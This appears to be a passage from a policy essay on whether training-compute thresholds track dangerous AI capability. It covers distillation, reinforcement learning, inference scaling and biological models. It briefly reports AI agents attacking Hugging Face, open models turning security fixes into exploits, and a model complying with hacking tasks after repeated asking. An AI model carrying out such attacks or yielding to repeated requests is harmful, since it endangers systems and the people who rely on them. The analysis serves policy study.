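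The four-month lag also applies only to users with access to a data centre. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that the software for running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single data-centre chip scored 23 points below. An attacker can rent bigger hardware, but then a hosting company may notice. Attackers have to wait longer before they can run a comparable model unobserved at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 Epoch finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

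### How much compute the open models took

Most leading open-weight models since Llama 3.1 have used less training compute than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with two closed models for comparison. Epoch labels its estimates for both closed models as speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
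| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 141 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | not given |
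| Grok 4 (xAI, closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with about 1/86 as much compute. DeepSeek gained 13 points in a year while its training compute grew by less than a third, so most of the gain must have come from better methods, better data or copying.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is 3% below the European threshold, well within the 30% error that the Commission allows, so it could be on either side. Which side it falls on may also depend on how much post-training compute one counts.

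Kimi K3 is harder to place relative to the thresholds. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, but each layer sends each token to only 16 of its 896 small sub-networks, called experts, along with two that every token uses. The layer sizes in *GC-MoE K3* (2026) imply roughly 93 layers and about 67 billion parameters in use per token, not counting those that handle attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 25 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for V4 Pro, and if Moonshot used a similar number, Kimi K3 is somewhat above that threshold. Reaching California's threshold would take about 250 trillion tokens, which is very unlikely.

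### How distillation works

A small developer can follow the leaders without copying their models, as Magic says it did when it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with a fiftieth of the compute. But it is often quicker to train a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher).

The developer first collects tasks in the areas where it wants the student to improve, such as programming problems. It then has the teacher attempt each one, usually several times, and saves the answers along with any visible working. Next it discards the bad answers. For a programming problem, it can run the code and keep only the attempts that pass the tests. Finally, it trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as in pretraining. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.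 The student then learns more from each example, because the probabilities also show which other tokens were nearly as likely.

Training a student on a teacher's answers takes little computation. A student that uses 49 billion parameters per token, like DeepSeek V4 Pro, and trains on 10 billion tokens of answers would need 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 10^10, or about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token, writing the answers takes another 2 × 10^21, because producing a token takes only about a third as many operations per parameter as learning from one. The total is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or one two-thousandth of what DeepSeek V4 Pro took to train. Discarded answers would add to this, but even with ten discarded for every one kept, the total would be well under 1% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's training computation.

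The cost is also modest. Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $15 for each cyber task that it could solve reliably. At that price, a follower could buy 10,000 worked solutions of similar length for about $150,000. Training a model with as much compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro used would cost almost $7 million, even at Heim and Koessler's optimistic chip price.

Most of the saving from distillation comes from not having to discover the answers. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 200 attempts. To teach it by reinforcement learning, the developer has to run about 200 attempts to get one success to reward. If a teacher model solves such problems half the time, the developer gets a success about every two attempts. The student still needs a good base model, because it can't learn much from a proof or an exploit it lacks the background to follow. A few billion tokens of answers do not replace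 trillions of tokens of pretraining, although distillation can also make pretraining cheaper, as DistilBERT's thirtyfold saving showed.

How much the leading open models owe to distillation is disputed. thezvi describes GLM-5.2 as distilled from Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips that US law bars from export to China. If both accusations are true, Moonshot benefited from both distillation and extra compute, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

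The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced hacking, so a developer that collects Claude's answers gets few examples of it. AISI and CAISI tested the US models with these safeguards off and saw skills that a developer copying their answers could hardly have accessed. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on such tasks. If it is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of its most dangerous skills, but they would not stop it, because a developer can add its own hacking training once the distilled model programs well.

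### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

A student model can surpass its teacher on tasks where the developer can check the answers. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 30% of the time. In ten attempts, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.7^10). If the developer trains the student only on the successes, the student may learn to solve such problems on most first attempts, which the teacher could not do. The student may also start from a better base model or learn from several teachers with different strengths. After distillation, the student's developer can continue with reinforcement learning, because the student now succeeds often enough to learn quickly.

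If the teacher model never succeeds at a task, its answers give the student no successful examples to imitate, so the follower has to find a solution itself. It then faces the same search as the leader, usually with less compute. A student could still surpass its teacher in a narrow field and be the first to reach a dangerous skill there, but to lead in all fields, its developer would have to stop relying on other developers' models.

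### Whether the teacher's compute should count

The Commission leaves out the teacher's training compute, so a European developer in the example above would add only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to its total, however large the teacher was. This makes the total a poor guide to what the student can do.

Adding all of the teacher's compute would be worse, because someone who fine-tuned a tiny model on a thousand answers from a 10^26 model would have a frontier model under California's definition. Counting a fraction would make more sense, but nobody knows how to measure what share of a teacher's ability a student has picked up. The follower usually doesn't know the compute of a closed teacher either, and may not know how much of its web text came from one. It seems better to keep the totals separate and ask developers whether they trained on the outputs of a model above the threshold, as the first version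 of New York's law did for expensive distilled models.

Regulators would have trouble checking developers' answers about distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers to report their own compute. None of them has an independent technical way to confirm that a developer has not used distillation to stay below a threshold. The teacher model's owner might notice millions of suspicious requests, but a developer that distils from a downloaded open-weight model sends the owner no requests.

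### What copying does to the claims

Distillation fits the relative claim because someone has to train the teacher model first. If leaders stopped advancing, followers would soon have nothing better to copy. A regulator that examined every new frontier model would therefore see most dangerous skills before followers could copy them, provided the frontier models came from the largest runs. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models makes that condition doubtful, but copying gives no further reason to doubt it.

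The evidence from open models counts against the fixed-line claim. None of the open models in the table is close to 10^26 FLOP, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a leading closed model from five months earlier on AISI's short hacking tasks. Kimi K3, which is almost certainly far below that line too, took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP does a little better, since it may cover Kimi K3 and perhaps DeepSeek V4 Pro.

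A defender of California's threshold can argue that officials should learn about these skills from the frontier models and don't need to examine every copy. This is enough only if the copies are much less harmful than the originals.

### What a few months are worth to defenders

The harm claim assumes that society prepares during the lag. When a closed model first becomes good at finding vulnerabilities, its developer can give security teams early access. The teams can then search their own software for flaws and send users fixes before an open model with the same skill appears. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would catch up between August and November, though AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

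They may have taken longer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If Barry's lag of six to seven months is measured back from that date, GLM-5.3 was on par with models from January or February and had not yet matched the April models.

GLM-5.3 was already dangerous. When Mozilla fixes a security hole in Firefox, it publishes the changed code before all users have received the update, so an attacker can read the fix to find the hole. According to a late October report listed in Epoch AI's overview, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. The usual preparation does little against this, because every new fix gives attackers another opening. Software makers would have to close the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

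Open release also removes the other protections. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI notes that these options are gone for good once people have downloaded the parameters, and that users can easily train away a model's refusals. Often they do not need to, as DeepSeek V4 Pro refused AISI's hacking tasks only occasionally, and then complied after being asked again a few times. The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both could solve every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

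A hypothetical example shows how well defenders would have to prepare. Suppose that every month 1,000 people try to use a model for attacks that would succeed with its help, and that a closed model's safeguards stop 95% of them. Over six months, 300 attacks succeed. Then someone publishes an open model with the same skill and no working safeguards. If defenders have used the six months to make half of the attacks fail, 500 still succeed in the first month. For fewer attacks to succeed in the open model's first year than in the closed model's six months, defenders would have to stop more than 97.5% of them.

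The example weakens the harm claim in some ways. Fewer criminals can run a model that needs eight data-centre chips than can open an account with OpenAI. Frontier models can also do harm without a malicious user, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and the lag between frontier and open models doesn't protect anyone from that. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself against that attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can later stop millions.

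Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies in the same article that a hospital cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. I expect a few months would be enough for a browser maker with its own security team, but far too little for a hospital that runs old software on machines it cannot easily switch off.

Preparing against biological weapons takes even longer. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but new vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and checks on orders for dangerous DNA take years to put in place. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US comparison models. The harm claim is therefore most believable for well-defended software and weakest for biology, where the world would be about as exposed to a follower released six months later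 as it was to the leader.

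## Capability added after pretraining

A developer that is behind can improve its model with little compute by training it to imitate a stronger one. The leading developers have no stronger model to imitate, but since 2024 they have also been able to add capability with little compute by training a pretrained model further to reason through problems. The more of a model's dangerous capability comes from this later training, the less a regulator can learn from the size of the pretraining run.

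### How reinforcement learning improves a pretrained model

Pretraining makes a model good at continuing text, and the plausible continuations of a mathematics problem include many wrong answers. A pretrained model can therefore often solve a hard problem once in several tries without being reliable at it. To make it more reliable, the developer collects problems whose answers a program can check and has the model attempt each one several times. The program scores every attempt, and the training software calculates how much better or worse it was than the average:

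advantage = score of the attempt − average score for that problem

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. Developers use several variants of this calculation. Over many thousands of problems, the model picks up habits that tend to go with success, such as checking an intermediate result or dropping an approach that isn't working. These habits take extra tokens, so the model also learns to reason longer before it answers. The added reliability matters most on long tasks, where one failed step can ruin the attempt.

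Training after pretraining can improve a model a lot for the compute it uses. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), an essay by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of additional pretraining would hardly have changed the score. This comparison is weaker evidence, because OpenAI may not have built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also reasoned for much longer on each question.

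Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that reinforcement learning works only on a model that is already good. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. In the essay that accompanied OpenAI's loss curve, Jakub Pachocki treats reinforcement learning as one of several ways to bring out abilities latent in a pretrained model. He notes that GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning before OpenAI trained models specifically to do it. If he is right, the models with the best pretraining still have the most potential. But two models with equal potential can differ greatly in how much of it their developers have brought out. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 give some idea of the size of that difference.

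### OpenAI's loss curve

Raschka explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, since e^(−0.91) is about 0.40. At 0.76, the typical probability is about 47%.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

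The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

The figures support his reading of the graph. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.06 between the two models, less than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Even 0.06 is probably an overestimate, because the fitted line includes that earlier drop. Over nearly the same period, the best ECI score rose by 24 points.

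The graph doesn't fully support his conclusion. Erdil estimates that leading models after GPT-4 had roughly a tenth as many parameters, and reaching the same loss with a much smaller model takes better pretraining. OpenAI seems to have used its better methods to make models cheaper to run, which made reinforcement learning and long reasoning affordable. So pretraining may have contributed a good deal to OpenAI's progress without lowering the loss.

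The graph may also understate progress. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi passes on a concern that the graph does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would cover more text and be harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 (0.91 / 0.95) instead of 0.91. A model that improved on that by 0.05 would score the same as GPT-4, and the graph would show no progress.

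thezvi also reports a broader worry from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since the test data set is small. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, which it describes as close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The low scores are therefore not limited to models that OpenAI trained, which makes one kind of measurement error less likely. But a fault in the data set would affect both companies' results, and one small sample of one company's code is a narrow basis for judging general ability.

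The curve doesn't show how large the training runs were. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training FLOP, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's own curve, which includes a more direct comparison. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

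| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (almost three years later) | little difference, as thezvi reads the graph | ECI of 125.8 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5, which preceded GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | similar, as thezvi reads the graph | GPT-4.5 disappointed many people; GPT-5.5 was about 8 ECI points above GPT-5 |
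| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet (June 2024 to February 2025) | almost identical, according to Kaplan | 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index |

Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so the ten-point gain across the Sonnet models probably came from what Anthropic did after pretraining. The models may even share a single pretrained model. But the comparison does not show how much compute the gain took. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first Claude model with an extended reasoning mode. If Anthropic scored it with that mode on, some of its seven-point lead over 3.6 came from extra inference compute.

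It is also hard to tell how big a ten-point gain is. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about that organisation, Anthropic adapted the ECI by adding many benchmarks of its own, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Both scales still rank the models, and the order of the Sonnets is clear.

The OpenAI pair in the middle row is more relevant to danger. GPT-5.5 made one of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK AI Security Institute had measured, yet its pretraining loss was about the same as that of GPT-4.5, which had disappointed people fourteen months earlier. A regulator who ranked the two by loss would have rated them about equal. Ranking them by pretraining compute might have put GPT-4.5, the less dangerous model, first, because it was an unusually large run and OpenAI may have learned to reach the same loss with less compute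 by 2026.

Pretraining still matters for dangerous skills. OpenAI reports that transformative abilities in cyber security and mathematics appeared as its models' losses fell below 0.8. thezvi objects that almost everything about AI models improves over time, so the lower loss need not have caused the new abilities. The Sonnet and GPT-5.5 comparisons show that capability can rise a lot while loss stays constant, but nobody has published the opposite test, in which a developer gives the same post-training to pretrained models with different losses.

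Reinforcement learning may also explain why progress has sped up. Epoch AI dates the faster growth in the best ECI score to April 2024 and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents that help with AI research, while nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. The two speed-ups are similar in size, which fits nostalgebraist's explanation. The timing fits less well, because Anthropic had already released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the later speed-up would have to come from an increase in the scale of reinforcement learning.

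Outsiders don't have enough evidence to settle this question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

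Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into making attempts and learning from them. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, produces 1.6 × 10^11 tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the reinforcement learning in this example adds 0.7% to the computation.

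Suppose the tasks get harder, so each attempt runs to 100,000 tokens, and the model works through the whole problem set ten times. Reinforcement learning then takes a hundred times as much compute, or 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 42% of the new total.

Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as its pretraining, or about 17% of the total. Leading developers do not appear to have published this breakdown for any 2026 model.

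Epoch AI also reports that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, but that pace cannot have lasted long. If reasoning training had started at a tenth of pretraining compute in December 2024 and grown tenfold every five months, it would have reached about 15 times pretraining compute by March 2026, even with pretraining compute growing 4.5-fold a year. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP in total. At a ratio of 15 to 1, their pretraining would have taken at most about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek V4 Pro's 9.7 × 10^24. That is hard to believe given Anthropic's budget, though its totals may exclude reinforcement learning. The public evidence for 2026 is consistent with reasoning training taking anywhere from a fifth to well over half of total training compute.

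### Whether adding post-training to the total is enough

The simplest response is to count the extra compute. In a January 2025 working paper, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo doubted that the AI Act's wording on cumulative training compute would cover reasoning models unless officials stretched it quite far. The Commission's later guidelines largely settle the point for training because, like California's law, they generally count such compute. In the example above, pretraining used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, and the larger amount of reinforcement learning brings the total to about 1.5 × 10^25, well over the threshold, so a rule that covered only pretraining would have missed the model.

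Epoch AI gives three reasons why the total compute used in pretraining and post-training can still be a misleading measure of a model's capability. Some training compute raises capability more than the rest, developers also use compute outside these two stages, and a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training.

The trouble with adding unlike kinds of compute can be made concrete with the rough finding that explained GPT-5, that tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. If the two are exactly equal in this respect, then in suitable units:

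capability = ln(P) + ln(R)

When reinforcement-learning compute is 1% of pretraining compute, an additional operation of reinforcement learning is worth about 100 of pretraining. When the two amounts of compute are equal, an additional operation of either is worth the same.

If one developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and another uses 50%, with the same total, T, the product of pretraining compute (P) and reinforcement learning compute (R) is about 0.01 × T^2 for the first model and 0.25 × T^2 for the second. If capability depends on this product, the first developer needs about five times the total compute (the square root of 25) to match the second. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in an even split would then be as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in the older 1% split, but would have only one-fifth of the compute needed to reach the threshold in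 California's law.

The formula is only a sketch. The returns to reinforcement learning depend on how good the pretrained model is, and they may fall faster than the formula assumes because developers run short of good tasks. But the formula suggests that the problem is partly temporary. Once most developers divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in similar proportions, models with the same total compute will be more alike, and regulators could lower the threshold once to allow for the change. Epoch AI is less hopeful about simple updates to the threshold, because training methods keep changing and researchers don't understand well how they interact.

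Compute outside the main stages is harder to account for. Developers use other models to write training examples, filter data and build practice tasks. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model, an unusually high share. Moonshot had models generate practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. Many developers also train reward models, which score attempts that no simple program can check. OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

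A broad rule such as the Commission's could be read to include much of this work, but someone has to decide which models to count it toward. If a reward model helps train ten others, adding all its compute to each model's total would count the same compute ten times. Epoch AI's compute estimates leave such uses out, so its figures for models like Grok 4 and GPT-5 may be too low by different amounts.

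A report about Claude suggests that an ordinary total of a model's training compute could miss a lot. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Anthropic successfully trained a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus but didn't release it. Anthropic reportedly used it to write training data and judge answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much cheaper to run. Anthropic's previous Opus model cost customers $75 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for Sonnet.

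If that is true, some of the improvement in the Sonnet models came from a larger run that was not counted in Sonnet's own total. This partly helps the defence, because the gain still depended on a large run, and a regulator who examined unreleased models would have found it. But a regulator who looked only at released models and their totals would have seen a series of mid-sized models improving with no visible cause.

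Developers plan large pretraining runs months ahead, which is why Heim and Koessler thought that compute gave early warning. But developers can continue reinforcement learning in stages after releasing a model. A model could start below the compute threshold and cross it two updates later, or become much more capable without crossing it at all. Unless developers keep updating and reporting the compute total, officials would be relying on a figure that was correct only at release.

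### More computation per task

A model can also become more capable without further training if its user gives it more computation for each task. It can then reason for longer, make several attempts and keep the best, or work alongside copies of itself. According to Epoch AI, capability can also come from tools and surrounding software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which lets a model use files and external programs for coding tasks.

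Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the EU threshold, the revoked US executive order and emerging UK practice, and found that all three attach duties to training compute and none to inference. He suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training for a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 for a model that compensates with long reasoning or many samples. That is an illustration and not a measurement, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts shows how such a trade could work. If a model succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

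1 − (1 − p)^n

Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. With so few tests, the true rate could be much lower, and at 2% the same 22 attempts would have only a 36% chance of producing a success. Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognise a success and tolerate the failures. Hackers usually know when they have broken into a network, though failed attempts may alert its owner. Someone following a model's instructions for a biological weapon may have no easy way to tell which of 22 answers is right.

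More spending does not always help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a 2026 test in which METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers in a public contest had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so the easy improvements were gone. GPT-5.5 sped up training by a further 1% or so, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no speed-up that METR could distinguish from noise.

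METR estimates, very roughly, that human contributors need about $2,500 of work for each 1%. By that estimate, even the best AI model was better value than people only on budgets up to about $3,300. The test does not isolate the effect of inference compute, because the $10,000 also had to cover the models' experiments and METR did not compare one model at two budgets. But on this task, a generous budget did not let an older model match a newer one. The Decoder adds that METR saw a similar pattern in earlier tests, where AI agents did well on cheap tasks but fell behind people as tasks got harder and budgets grew.

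Defenders of the claim can use this result, and they can also argue that heavy inference needs a lot of hardware. Running a thousand copies of a leading model for days takes a data centre, and the companies with the most chips for inference are mostly the ones that train the largest models. These companies can also give their best model as much inference compute as anyone gives a weaker one. The argument is good for harms that depend on scale, such as attacking thousands of targets at once. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and few other organisations could have run that many copies of such a capable model.

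The argument is much weaker for harms that need only one success. Suppose a smaller model uses 50 billion parameters per token and makes 100 attempts at a task, with a million tokens each. Each attempt takes about 10^17 FLOP, ignoring the extra computation needed for long texts, so all 100 take about 10^19. An H100 chip running at a tenth of its peak speed would finish in about 28 hours, which would cost about $50 at Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price.

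In Ansari's illustration, replacing a training run of 10^26 FLOP with one of 10^24 saves about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the smaller model needs an extra 10^19 FLOP of inference per task, it would use up that saving after nearly ten million tasks. A company with many millions of customers would therefore rather train the larger model. An attacker who wants to break into one hospital would need far less compute with the smaller model, even after many attempts, as long as that model can succeed at all.

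Cloud companies would also have trouble noticing that attacker. A large training run uses thousands of chips for months and has an identifiable customer. Inference, as Ansari points out, consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of which come from other programs. A hundred attempts spread over a week would look like ordinary use, and someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips does not have to send its developer any requests.

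## Small specialised models and new learning methods

Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, and reinforcement learning needs a good pretrained model to improve, so both still depend on a large training run somewhere. A developer could avoid that dependence by training a small model for a single dangerous field, where broad knowledge matters less. Small specialised models already exist, most notably in biology. Someone might also discover a general learning method that needs far less computation than language models do. This is speculative, but the human brain suggests that it is possible.

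### Biological models

Biological sequence models learn from DNA or proteins in much the way that language models learn from text. A DNA model predicts the next letter of a genome, and the patterns it picks up can help researchers interpret mutations or design new sequences. One of the largest is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, developed with Nvidia and three universities. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* calls it the largest AI model for biology to date, trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from over 128,000 genomes. The version that NVIDIA (2025) lists as evo2-40b has 40 billion parameters, so the usual formula gives:

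6 × 4 × 10^10 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute was less than a quarter of the European threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's. The Arc Institute says Evo 2 is similar in scale to the most powerful language models. That is fair for the amount of data, but Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 17 times as much compute.

US Executive Order 14110 set a compute threshold that would have covered Evo 2. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) credits the order with the first compute threshold in force. The order's general threshold was 10^26 operations, but it set a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, developers above the lower threshold had to report to the federal government on their cybersecurity, their red-teaming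 (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) and other steps to manage risk. Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times the lower threshold. But President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out.

The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have built an index that assesses the risks of advanced biological tools. Zakaria (2026), who presents that work in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, treats design tools as a different kind of threat from language models. Tools that speed up work on drugs and vaccines could also help someone develop a new pathogen or get around existing countermeasures. RAND's follow-up project, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, gives models that design proteins or predict viral mutations as examples.

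A chatbot adds risk mainly by explaining things to untrained people. A biological design tool is more likely to extend what a trained biologist can do, and it produces only a sequence or a prediction, which someone still has to make or test in a laboratory. Fewer people could misuse a design tool, but they might achieve something that a chatbot's advice would not make possible.

General AI agents may weaken that distinction. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers the risks of using agents with biological tools. If an agent can choose a biological tool, run it and interpret the results, its user needs less training. This partly supports the case for compute thresholds, because the danger then also depends on the general model, which a threshold may cover. But an open-weight agent a few months behind the frontier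 may be able to operate the same tools.

The tools seem to have improved gradually. In the spring of 2026, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported "steady, incremental progress".

### Whether general thresholds should catch them

Defenders can reply that nobody designed the European or Californian threshold to catch a DNA model. Heim and Koessler propose compute thresholds only for general-purpose models and leave dangerous low-compute models partly to other regulation. They add that in a full framework for AI, most requirements should not depend on training compute. The European rules on systemic risk likewise apply only to general-purpose models, and California's definition only to broadly trained ones, so a model trained only on DNA would probably fall outside both even at 10^27 FLOP.

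This is a fair defence of the general thresholds, but it limits the relative claim to general-purpose models. It also depends on those other regulations existing, and in the United States the most direct one ended when the executive order was revoked.

Bringing back the 10^23 FLOP threshold would help only somewhat, because training compute is a poor measure of what a biological model has learned. Two equally large models trained with the same compute would have very different potential for misuse if one learned from genomes that include dangerous pathogens and the other from genomes that leave them out. A run of 10^23 FLOP also costs only about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's optimistic chip price, so the threshold would cover many of the university groups that they wanted to spare.

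Recent proposals focus on restricting access. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND recommended nine measures in August, including protecting biological tools and datasets and making weapon materials harder to obtain.

### A puzzle solver with seven million parameters

Small models can also do well at tasks that look like general reasoning. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested it on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new grid. The model scored 45% on the first version and 8% on the harder second version, outscoring several far larger language models of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 4.9% on the second version.

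The model makes up for its small size by going over each puzzle many times. It keeps a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In the version for hard Sudoku puzzles, it revises the notes six times and then uses them to revise the answer, and it does this three times per round. After the maximum of 16 rounds, the puzzle has passed through the equivalent of 672 layers, although the network has only two. During training, the software corrects the draft answer after every round, so the model learns to improve a wrong answer instead of having to get it right the first time.

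A small model trained on only about 1,000 Sudoku puzzles solved 87% of some 423,000 new ones. A larger version, with four layers but fewer repetitions, solved 80%. With so few examples, a larger network can memorise the training puzzles without learning a method that works on new ones, so more compute would not necessarily have helped.

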